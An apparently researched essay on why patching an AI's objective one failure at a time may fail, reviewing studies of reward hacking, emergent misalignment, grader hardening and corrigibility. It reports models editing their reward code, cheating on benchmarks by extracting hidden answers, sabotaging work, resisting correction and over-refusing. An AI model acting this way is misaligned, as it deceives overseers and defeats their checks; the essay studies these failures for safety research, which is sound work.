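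In his main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI does so. It switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list of prohibited substances, and it considers inventing a new one. They penalize forcing any mind-altering drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do this, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise voluntary heroin use. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it, and it considers altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

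The example assumes favorable conditions for the programmers. They can see the AI's plans before it acts, and it lets them change its objective until the last step. They still have trouble because each penalty covers only what they have already thought of, while the AI keeps gaining new options.

As a human analogy, Yudkowsky notes that when a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses that care only about the letter of the law often move to one that barely complies. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives a general name to problems like this, which simple fixes tend to move elsewhere. The name is a warning against naive solutions, but it doesn't mean that no solution exists.

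### A worked example

Suppose an AI system scores every plan by how much happiness it produces and picks the plan with the highest score. Its designers want it to help people with their chores, which scores 6, but three bad plans score higher. Each time the system picks a bad plan, the designers ban that plan by subtracting 100 points from its score.

| Plan | Original score | After one ban | After two bans | After three bans | With a new score |
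|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | **10** | −90 | −90 | −90 | 2 |
| Give people cocaine | 9.8 | **9.8** | −90.2 | −90.2 | 1.9 |
| Pay others to give people heroin | 9.7 | 9.7 | **9.7** | −90.3 | 1.8 |
| Help people with their chores | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | **6** |

The bold figure in each column marks the plan the system picks. The designers need three bans to get the plan they wanted. If 300 bad plans scored above 6, they would need 300 bans, because banning one plan doesn't lower the score of any other.

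In the last column, the designers drop the bans and instead change the score to count only happiness that people still endorse a year later. All three drug plans then score below 6, and the system picks the chores.

The last two columns lead to the same choice, so the designers can't tell the two repairs apart by watching what the system does. Suppose the system becomes more capable and finds a way to alter people's brains so that they make opiates, a plan that gets 9.6 on the original score. None of the three bans covers this plan, so the patched system picks it. On the new score, the plan might get 1.7, and the system would carry on with the chores. The 2016 plexus-utils patch was similarly misleading because it passed the obvious test but left the path to `target_EVIL` open.

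A change to the score has to be large enough as well as general. If the designers subtracted 3 points from every plan that affects people's brain chemistry, the drug plans would score 7, 6.8 and 6.7 and still beat the chores, so the deduction has to be more than 4 points. It also must not apply to plans that people want. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers have to adjust one penalty because it leads the AI to try to close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. Microsoft's PrintNightmare patch also had a harmful side effect, since it stopped customers' printers from working.

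### Why Yudkowsky compares this with computer security

An AI system that picks high-scoring plans can be compared with an attacker even if it isn't hostile to anyone. Yudkowsky defends this comparison in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist. The professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs, and supposes that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input may find one quickly.

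The professional adds that the adversary matters less than "the optimization part". Any process that strongly selects for particular outcomes can push a system into states that would never come up by chance. On this view, a search for high scores resembles an attack, whatever the motive, because both reach rare cases the designers did not consider.

The conversation also distinguishes two ways to protect a file of passwords. One is to encrypt the file and hide the key somewhere else on the disk. Encrypting that key too, and so on until there are seven keys in seven places, doesn't add independent defences, because an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly can probably read all seven. The better way is to store only a hash of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer repeats the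 calculation and compares the results. An attacker who steals the file still doesn't have anything the computer will accept as a password.

Yudkowsky calls the habit of blocking each imagined attack "ordinary paranoia", though he says such defences are often worth having as a second line. He thinks the deeper skill is to remove an assumption that the system's safety depends on, such as the assumption that nobody can read the disk. For AI, this means designers should never run a search that would hurt people if it succeeded, and should not count on having blocked every harmful result. He would rather have an operator approve the methods an AI may use than list those it may not. Bash's patch 27 and the second SharePoint patch also specify what is allowed instead of what is forbidden.

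### Testing the analogy

The comparison between patching software and patching an objective rests on four premises:

1. The incentive survives the patch.
2. Close alternatives to the blocked option exist.
3. The search finds them.
4. The patch names the instance that someone saw and leaves the root cause in place.

If any one of these is false, the sequence of patches ends. The security cases support them to different degrees.

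A security patch doesn't change what an attacker wants, so the JScript attackers had the same reason to break in after each fix. Banning one plan likewise leaves an AI's objective unchanged, so a system that keeps maximizing that objective has the same incentive after the ban. But attackers also consider how much effort an attack takes, and when browsers became harder to exploit, some seem to have turned to other software. An optimizer will also give up on bad plans once the best one left scores lower than the intended plan.

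In JScript, one mistake produced five flaws that differed by only a few lines of script. But Li and Paxson estimated that only about 7% of security fixes were incomplete, so most patches apparently leave attackers no close alternative, or none that anyone has found. Arbital explains why an AI's objective might be harder to patch. If designers forbid a program to take the centre square in noughts and crosses, they can check the other eight squares and be sure that none works just like the centre, but nobody can check every chemical or trick that has roughly the effect of heroin.

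The danger is greatest when an AI has a very large number of options and its designers can't define success. Chess meets only the first condition. It is far too complicated for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program can recognize checkmate exactly, so its designers don't have to keep patching its definition of winning. An AI that sorts parcels should have fewer substitutes for a forbidden action than one with the goal of making people happy.

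A variant does no harm until somebody finds it. The sibling path in plexus-utils was open for more than nine years, with no sign that anyone attacked it. The quality of the search also matters a lot, since later Rowhammer programs succeeded on far more memory modules than TRRespass had.

Suppose a task has a million possible plans, and 100 of them are bad but score higher than the intended one. A weak search that looks at 1,000 random plans has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the 100. A strong search that looks at 100,000 is almost certain to find one. If the designers ban 10 of the bad plans, the weak search's chance falls to about 9%, but the strong search is still almost certain to find a bad plan. To bring the strong search's chance down to 10%, they would have to ban 99 of the 100. The same bans that seem adequate for today's system could therefore fail for a successor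 that searches more plans.

An attacker usually has to study a patch to find what it missed, but an optimizer's ordinary search for high scores leads it to whatever the patch left out. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post about Yudkowsky's argument, offers an early example. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, devised strategies for a naval war game. Several times, when a rule change blocked one of its strategies, it found a new one close to the old.

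The people who write a patch decide whether it targets a single instance or the root cause. Microsoft's June 2020 patch for splwow64 targeted the instance, while Weimer's change to Bash targeted the root cause. The analogy therefore depends partly on a prediction that AI developers will mostly write narrow patches like Microsoft's.

A commenter on the Arbital entry doubts this. Yudkowsky calls him Paul, and he is probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He agrees that an AI told to maximize something except in certain listed ways "looks totally doomed", so he expects sensible developers not to build one and to look for designs that don't maximize an explicit goal. Yudkowsky replies that such designs would probably turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the details.

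Competent software developers have often released narrow patches when a better one was simple, so it would be optimistic to assume that AI companies won't. Yudkowsky worries about the same short-term pressure to make today's system look well behaved. But the security record can't show whether a system without an explicit goal would become a maximizer.

### Changing the objective

The most important difference is that software developers can't change what an attacker wants, while AI developers choose the AI's objective and can change it. No patch to Internet Explorer could have stopped the JScript attackers from wanting to spy. In the worked example, changing the objective ended the sequence in one step.

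This advantage holds only if the designers know what to change the objective to and the system lets them change it. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* addresses the second condition, which depends on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction. The post compares changing a mind's core values to offering someone a pill that would make them want to commit murder. They would refuse, even if the pill also removed any guilt, because they object to murder now. A capable AI might likewise resist a new objective because the change would look bad according to its current one.

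Current systems don't always resist. In the discussion of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a critic quotes a researcher who found in tests that models stopped resisting shutdown entirely when the instructions put accepting it above finishing the task. That is encouraging, but following a clear instruction is easier than accepting a lasting change to one's aims, and someone had to think of the instruction. Still, developers regularly retrain their models now, and the objection applies mainly to future systems that understand what retraining would do and can prevent it.

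### Learning from a correction

A code patch runs exactly as written, so the 2016 check in plexus-utils could not infer what its developers intended. A trained AI system might be able to. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. A person would soon realize that the owners don't want any vases broken. The post proposes that the robot should treat each prohibition as an example and infer the general rule.

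Even the first prohibition requires some of this learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in different rooms and different light. The hope in the post is that a system given enough varied examples, such as not vacuuming the cat and not using bleach on paintings, could infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. The post leaves open whether this is possible, and its author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

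One commenter is optimistic because neural networks tend to find simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every vase colour nobody has mentioned. A participant in the discussion of *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* similarly argues that conventional programs are rigid and can't generalize, while AI systems are much less rigid.

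But the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. Suppose people reward an AI by pressing a button. Another commenter on the vase post notes that the hypothesis that the AI should get the button pressed may fit the evidence better than any account of what the people value. An AI that learns this rule would also generalize from each correction, but towards manipulating the people who press the button. In the vase example, a robot scolded only for breakages its owners see could learn to hide the pieces.

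Generalization therefore weakens the analogy, but it doesn't always help the designers. A code patch leaves neighbouring cases as they were, while a training correction may fix them, leave them alone or make some worse, so the designers have to test them to find out.

### Having a rule to restore

Security developers can usually compare a patch with the rule it is meant to restore, as the plexus-utils developers eventually did.

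There is no comparable rule for what people value. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", a single word, though the chemical boundary around the set of molecules that don't poison people is extremely complicated. Yudkowsky thinks an instruction to make people happy without doing anything bad involves at least as much detail. One instruction would be enough if designers could put the whole meaning of "bad" into the objective. Otherwise, he doubts that any practical number of labelled examples could supply what is missing.

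This argument is strongest for an AI with a very broad goal. Many corrections to an AI system involve much narrower rules, such as staying inside a test environment or leaving other people's files alone. Developers can state those rules about as well as they can state a rule for an archive extractor, and can enforce some of them in ordinary software outside the model. Much of human value remains unspecified, but some AI failures resemble the plexus-utils case more than the happiness example. People learn what "poisonous" means from examples without knowing the chemistry, so a learning system might not need the full description either.

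### When there is no second patch

The software industry has survived thousands of incomplete patches, though some of the damage was permanent, because vendors still controlled their code and could usually write another patch. In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers lose that control. The AI becomes able to prevent further edits before the last bad plan appears, so the programmers can't ban that plan even though they know what is wrong.

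Nobody has seen such a failure on that scale, and its likelihood is disputed. The argument affects the failure rate that designers should accept. A 7% rate of incomplete fixes is tolerable if each failure leads to a better patch, but far too high if a fix has to work the first time.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* says that designing a safe AI strains people's abilities in much the same way as designing a code that clever opponents can't break. But in a passage reproduced in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, the entry says the comparison has a limit. People can secure a file against a little brother, and perhaps against a major government, but they could not know they had secured anything against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are. The entry concludes that designers should avoid creating such an opponent at all. It says this rule has no strong analogue in computer security,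 where defenders can't choose who attacks them.

MIRI's dialogue applies this to a system that might improve itself overnight. The designers could guess how fast it will improve and rely on an operator to press a stop button in time. Or they could make the system pause after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval. The second design works even if the guess about speed is badly wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that it assumes the pause works, but a designer can test the pause more easily than a forecast.

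### Is security the wrong model?

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a response to a podcast interview, alignment researcher Quintin Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security tell us much about machine learning, because most fields aren't like security and machine learning is unusual even among the rest. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a trained model with little loss of performance, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol would probably ruin it. They can also double a model's size while changing almost nothing else, and the larger model usually works better.

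Pope mainly objects that training a model to have good values usually involves no adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But Pope considers a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time close to a full solution, because nothing in the training process adapts to defeat it. He accepts that users attack chatbots with carefully written prompts, but in those cases it is the user, not the model, who is searching for the flaw.

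He also points out that security researchers can easily tell when they have broken something, because the file is outside the directory or the password is on the screen. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a proposed flaw in a method is really a flaw. Their field therefore can't rely on attacks to identify good methods and real experts the way cryptography does.

Matthew Gray, who comments as Vaniver, replied that security is distinctive because "the system is thinking back". Pope answered that the laws governing training don't think back, but that a misaligned AI would, and a security mindset would be appropriate for dealing with one. Gray agreed with both points but still thinks designers need that mindset earlier, when they choose the training data and how to score the model, because those choices determine whether they end up with an adversary.

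Another commenter objected to Pope's advice not to reward an AI for bad actions, because designers can withhold rewards only for actions that come up in training. A deployed system may encounter an opportunity that never came up in training, just as humans encountered ice cream long after their tastes evolved. Pope had argued in the post that evolution is a poor comparison because it shaped how people learn rather than training their preferences directly. His point weakens the ice cream example but doesn't show that training will cover every important case.

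Pope's 99% and Yudkowsky's argument are compatible because Pope is counting training runs, while Yudkowsky is considering plans within a single system. If 1 training run in 100 goes wrong by chance, the other 99 produce good systems, and nothing selects the bad one. But if designers have banned 99 of 100 bad plans and the system compares every plan, it will pick the remaining bad plan every time. A 99% success rate is therefore excellent for training runs but nearly useless for banning plans. Which case applies depends on whether the trained system still scores the bad plans highly.

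Pope suggests that designers could improve on 99% by training several systems and having them check one another. If the failures were independent and the majority decided, three such systems would reach the wrong decision only about 3 times in 10,000. But systems with the same training data and scoring may well share their mistakes, as the seven hidden keys shared a disk, so the benefit depends on how different the systems are.

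Gray and Pope still disagree about how often training produces an adversary. Gray thinks most combinations of data and scoring would fail to produce good values, so designers have to choose very carefully. Pope thinks large models already generalize sensibly from limited feedback, because they learn so much about human behaviour before anyone starts correcting them. The history of software patches can't settle this, because it includes no program that learned from its patch.

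## What has happened when AI systems were corrected one failure at a time?

Researchers can test whether correcting one failure in a trained AI system also corrects similar ones by correcting the model, or the grader that scores it, and then looking for a related failure that the correction did not target. In most of these experiments, the correction fixed some related failures but not others. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test, because a correction tuned to one narrow test can look complete and do nothing elsewhere.

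### Defending image classifiers

An image classifier is a program trained to name what a picture shows. An attacker can fool one with an adversarial example, a picture whose pixels have been changed so slightly that a person would not notice. In a common test, the attacker may move each colour value up or down by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has 3,072 colour values. The attacker can therefore choose from up to 17^3072 (roughly 10^3780) versions of each picture, too many for anyone to block one by one.

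*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. To find changes to a picture that will make a classifier mislabel it, an attacker usually calculates a gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would respond to a small change in each colour value. Seven of the defences made this calculation fail, for example by adding a step with sudden jumps or by altering the picture at random. The classifiers still had their weak points, but an attacker using the standard method could no longer find them.

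Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and averaged over the random alterations. Six of the seven classifiers then labelled at most 9% of the attacked pictures correctly. The attack only partly broke the seventh, which still labelled 55% correctly. These defences had blocked one way of searching for adversarial examples, much as a narrow patch blocks the path used in the proof of concept.

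The other two defences used adversarial training, which doesn't rely on hiding the gradient. The developers repeatedly search for the permitted change that raises the classifier's error the most, then adjust the classifier to reduce that error. The better of the two defences kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. This is closer to a class-level fix, because it covers any change within the permitted size that the search can find. But Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

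Developers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Almost none did this in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen newer defences and got around every one. Most gave no real protection. The attackers needed no new techniques. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it, which is only a little better than rerunning a proof of concept.

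Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for all defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective. It also tested AI agents as attackers, and the best agent broke 21% of 51 real defence implementations, although Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

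Classifiers have become harder to fool, mostly through adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 defended models on CIFAR-10. The most robust classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% with a different attack of about the same size. On unaltered pictures, the most robust model scores 93.6%, while the best undefended model scores 99.5%. Larger and more varied pictures remain difficult. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested defended classifiers on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Eleven of them scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under attack, even though the permitted changes were only half as large.

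After more than a decade, a slight change chosen by an attacker still fools the best CIFAR-10 model about a quarter of the time. This supports Yudkowsky's worry that a strong search finds whatever a correction leaves out. It doesn't answer Pope's objection, because a classifier's attacker is a person who wants it to fail. Reward hacking doesn't require such a person, since the search that finds the flaw is the model's own training.

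### Correcting a model that has learned to hack its reward

A model hacks its reward when it scores well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not want. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could score well on the first by flattering a user's political views, and on a later one by marking its unfinished work as complete. The researchers then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been trained to do. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did in 100,000.

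The researchers next retrained the model not to game the early tasks. Afterwards it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop, so the correction partly carried over to a more serious failure that nobody had trained against. Tampering was rare even before the correction, at about 0.14% of trials, so the experiment is better evidence that some tampering remained than of how much the correction reduced it.

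In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying case. They gave a model information about ways to hack its reward, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to hack the tasks, and it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, though nobody had rewarded it for doing either. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault spreads into broad bad behaviour like this.

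Anthropic's team then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it used tools and took actions on its own. A developer who tested only chats would have concluded that the problem was fixed. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, as did preventing the hacking.

One correction was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this technique, inoculation prompting, as changing the training prompts so that they explicitly justify the unwanted behaviour. It probably works because a model rewarded for something it understands to be forbidden may learn to do forbidden things generally, and it is less likely to learn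 this if the prompt permits the hack. The technique limits what the model learns from exploiting the grader's flaw but doesn't fix the flaw, and it has no obvious equivalent in software patching.

Later studies support the technique but also show how easily it can go wrong. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack with these prompts scored about as well on alignment tests as models that never learned to hack. The researchers also tried to get the same benefit by training a model on artificial documents that taught it that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief, even when someone argued against it. But the belief did not limit the misalignment, so asking the model what it thought would have wrongly suggested that the correction had worked.

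*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the closest AI counterpart to an incomplete patch. It examined three corrections for models that had learned bad behaviour from narrow training: mixing harmless examples into the training data, retraining on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting. All three could appear to succeed under ordinary prompts, but when prompts resembled the original bad training data, the models showed the same broad misalignment as uncorrected models. The corrections did reduce how often the misalignment appeared. But a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks will probably be used heavily for coding, so the remaining failures may occur where people use it most.

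### Does the problem spread more easily than the repair?

Correcting a behaviour also requires detecting it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compared how far hacking and its detection spread between three faults: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), needlessly long answers, and gaming coding tests. Training a model to game coding tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

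Detectors trained on one fault were worse at catching the others when coding was involved. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and long answers, but only 0.55 to 0.62 between either of those and gaming coding tests. In this experiment, the habit of hacking spread between coding and the other faults even though the detectors mostly did not transfer. Training one correction on all three faults gave results close to those of separate corrections, which is encouraging for developers who already know which faults to include.

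Developers can also try to correct the reward itself. Companies often score a chatbot's answers with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers found the patterns that a chatbot used to win undeserved points, added them to the reward model's training data, and started again. This did not prevent reward hacking. The original reward model chose the better answer in 78.48% of test cases and the retrained one in 78.61%, so the standard accuracy figure gave little indication of how either would score answers from a chatbot trained to maximize its score.

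The researchers had more success when they looked for new patterns throughout training and penalized each as it appeared. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this let them train for longer and produced better answers. The method resembles the growing list of penalties in Yudkowsky's story about heroin. It may have worked here because the researchers added penalties as fast as the model found new patterns, whereas the AI in the story eventually gains options faster than the programmers can forbid them. The researchers acknowledge that their method can penalize a pattern only after the model has begun to show it.

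*Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports better results from penalties during training than from changes to the prompt. In a model that had already learned to hack, one prompting method reduced genuine success on the task to zero, and a milder version left it near 40%. A fixed penalty for each detected hack let genuine success recover and keep rising. All of these corrections needed some way to tell genuine success from hacking, and if developers had a perfect way to do that for every task, they could use it as the reward.

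### Repairing the grader

Many reward hacks exploit ordinary software, such as the program that checks whether a model has completed a coding task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed definition of success from hacks that exploit gaps in the environment. Developers can address the first kind by changing what they reward, and the second by fixing bugs and enforcing rules they had left unstated. The categories overlap, but the second is much closer to conventional security.

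The grader for *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, runs the model's code under an account that can't change the reward or read the expected answers. This blocks any attack that needs such access, so the developers don't have to list those attacks. Programs that pass the checks without doing the work were harder to stop. For example, a web-layout program could be right for most elements by always giving the most common value. The developers therefore gave credit only when every value for an element was correct, and they attacked their own graders to look for other shortcuts. For each attack that succeeded, they added a check and tested it against that attack and against correct solutions.

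*Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied answers from a project's history, leftover build files and duplicate source folders. The developers removed all three, along with installed copies of the same software, and protected the test files from changes. These fixes cover more than the first cheat anyone noticed, but they are still based on a list of places where an answer might be. The real rule is that the model's workspace should contain no copy of the answer, which is harder to check.

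Neither repair shows whether a determined search would find another hack. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first told three leading AI models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 computer tasks, and the models found a way to cheat on 323 of them, or 16%. One task asked for a virtual display that supported three screen sizes, and the models found three ways to fake it, where a check that caught one would have missed the other two.

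Zhong and colleagues then set one AI agent to attack each grader and another to repair it, as P2PATCH does for ordinary software. A solver, either a third agent or a known correct solution, tested whether the repaired grader still accepted honest work. The process ran for up to ten rounds. Finally, the researchers tested the graders with exploits from public reports and new attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that had made the repairs.

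| Share of attempts that passed the grader | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| New attacks by the stronger model | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench tests how well models write fast code for graphics processors. A common cheat is to tamper with the clock so that any program seems infinitely fast. The developers can check the clock for tampering or time the program from a separate process that it can't alter. Because all the tasks use the same grader, a repair discovered on one also protects the others. Terminal Bench covers many kinds of computer work with different graders, and the repairs there lowered the success rate of known exploits by only 11 percentage points. Better checking can't repair some of its tasks. In one,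 the model must erase a file by overwriting it several times, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

The graders accepted 98% of honest solutions on KernelBench only after the researchers removed two overly strict checks at the end. Before that, the last round's output rejected every honest solution. The researchers had not noticed that their repairs blocked the standard method most honest solutions use, because they tested each repair against a single correct program that didn't use it. When they relaxed the fifth-round graders in the same way, 61% of the stronger model's attacks succeeded, up from none, so those graders had been blocking cheats largely by rejecting everything.

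The repairing agent even reintroduced a problem it had already fixed. In the eleventh round, it noticed that a check was rejecting honest work and narrowed the check, which raised the share of honest solutions accepted to 94%. It later copied the strict version back from other tasks. WebKit's developers lost the "Zombie" fix in a similar way, during a code cleanup.

After the eighth round, the success rate of the known exploits was 0%, but the attacking agent kept finding new ones until the experiment stopped, helped by its access to the grader's code. The 0% rate therefore applies only to the exploits that were tested.

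Other projects are adopting parts of this process. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) accepts a new test only if it rejects the exploit and still passes the correct solution. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) sets a more demanding standard by attacking the grader again after every accepted repair.

### Cheating in current models

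These repairs have not made cheating rare among the strongest models. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

The cheating made the main result almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if the affected attempts are left out. METR doesn't regard any of these as a reliable measurement.

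METR did not test the model before and after a correction, so its report can't show that a particular correction failed. The wording of the tasks and prompts may also affect how often a model cheats. METR adds that a future model that cheats less visibly would not necessarily be safer, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

### Ten failures mitigated

The best evidence that corrections can spread comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked AI agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to help with something harmful. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor,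 and built on whatever scored best.

The researchers took several precautions against methods that merely fit the test:

- Each fault had three to five different tests, and a method had to improve all of them.
- The agents never saw the test questions, and they did not know about one further test that the researchers kept in reserve.
- A separate program checked that the trained model had not become much worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
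- Another AI model then questioned the trained model over several turns, inventing new situations that might bring out the fault.

The scoring enforced the first rule with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and then takes a root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one test, 50% on a second and none on a third. Its ordinary average is 43%, but its geometric mean is zero.

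For all ten faults, models corrected with the leading method did better than the uncorrected model on the held-out test. The chosen methods also did better in almost all the question-and-answer audits, and their gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. These results count against a simple version of the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, in which every correction covers only the cases its developers listed.

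Chen and colleagues also tried dropping the first precaution, letting the agents tune a correction for prompt injection on only one test. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2.0% on a second prompt injection test and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. When they repeated the experiment with three jailbreak tests, each team made progress on its own test, but the average change on tests it had not seen was close to zero.

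Tuning on one jailbreak test also rewarded models for refusing too much. On one test, methods that the researchers had rejected for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while the acceptable methods closed 28.6%. The KernelBench graders similarly rejected honest programs along with the cheats. In both experiments, a correction looked excellent on the first measure, but a second measure, of ordinary usefulness, exposed the problem.

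The study is therefore good evidence that a correction can generalize when developers test several forms of the same fault. It is weaker evidence about different faults that share a name, because the reserved test always covered the same mechanism as the tests used for tuning. For example, lying under pressure and lying because a user asks for it count as separate mechanisms, and Chen and colleagues warn that a correction for one may not help with the other. The web version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, could easily give the impression of a broader result.

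Faults counted as mitigated were also not necessarily eliminated. In the audits for deception, scored from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst), the winning method scored 5.7. A method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4, which is no worse given the margin of error, so the later improvements on the tests may not have made the model any more honest. The corrections also reduced performance at following instructions for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the check on general ability was too imprecise to reject drops of that size.

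Correcting one fault can make another worse, so in a further experiment the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, had to correct all ten together. It prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. This is impressive for so little data, but the agent had tuned the model on the same kind of audit that produced the score.

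Researchers now expect defences for image classifiers to be tested with attacks designed against each specific defence, but these corrections haven't been tested that way. The auditing model invents new situations without studying the correction and targeting what it may have missed. Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifier defences this way and broke thirteen that had passed their developers' tests. Language models may generalize better than those classifiers did, so a similar search might find little wrong with these corrections, but it still needs to be tried.

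Faults without a good test are even harder to correct, because the agents have no test result to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of safety research are difficult for anyone to check, so automated work could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems, or to faults that appear only during days of independent work.
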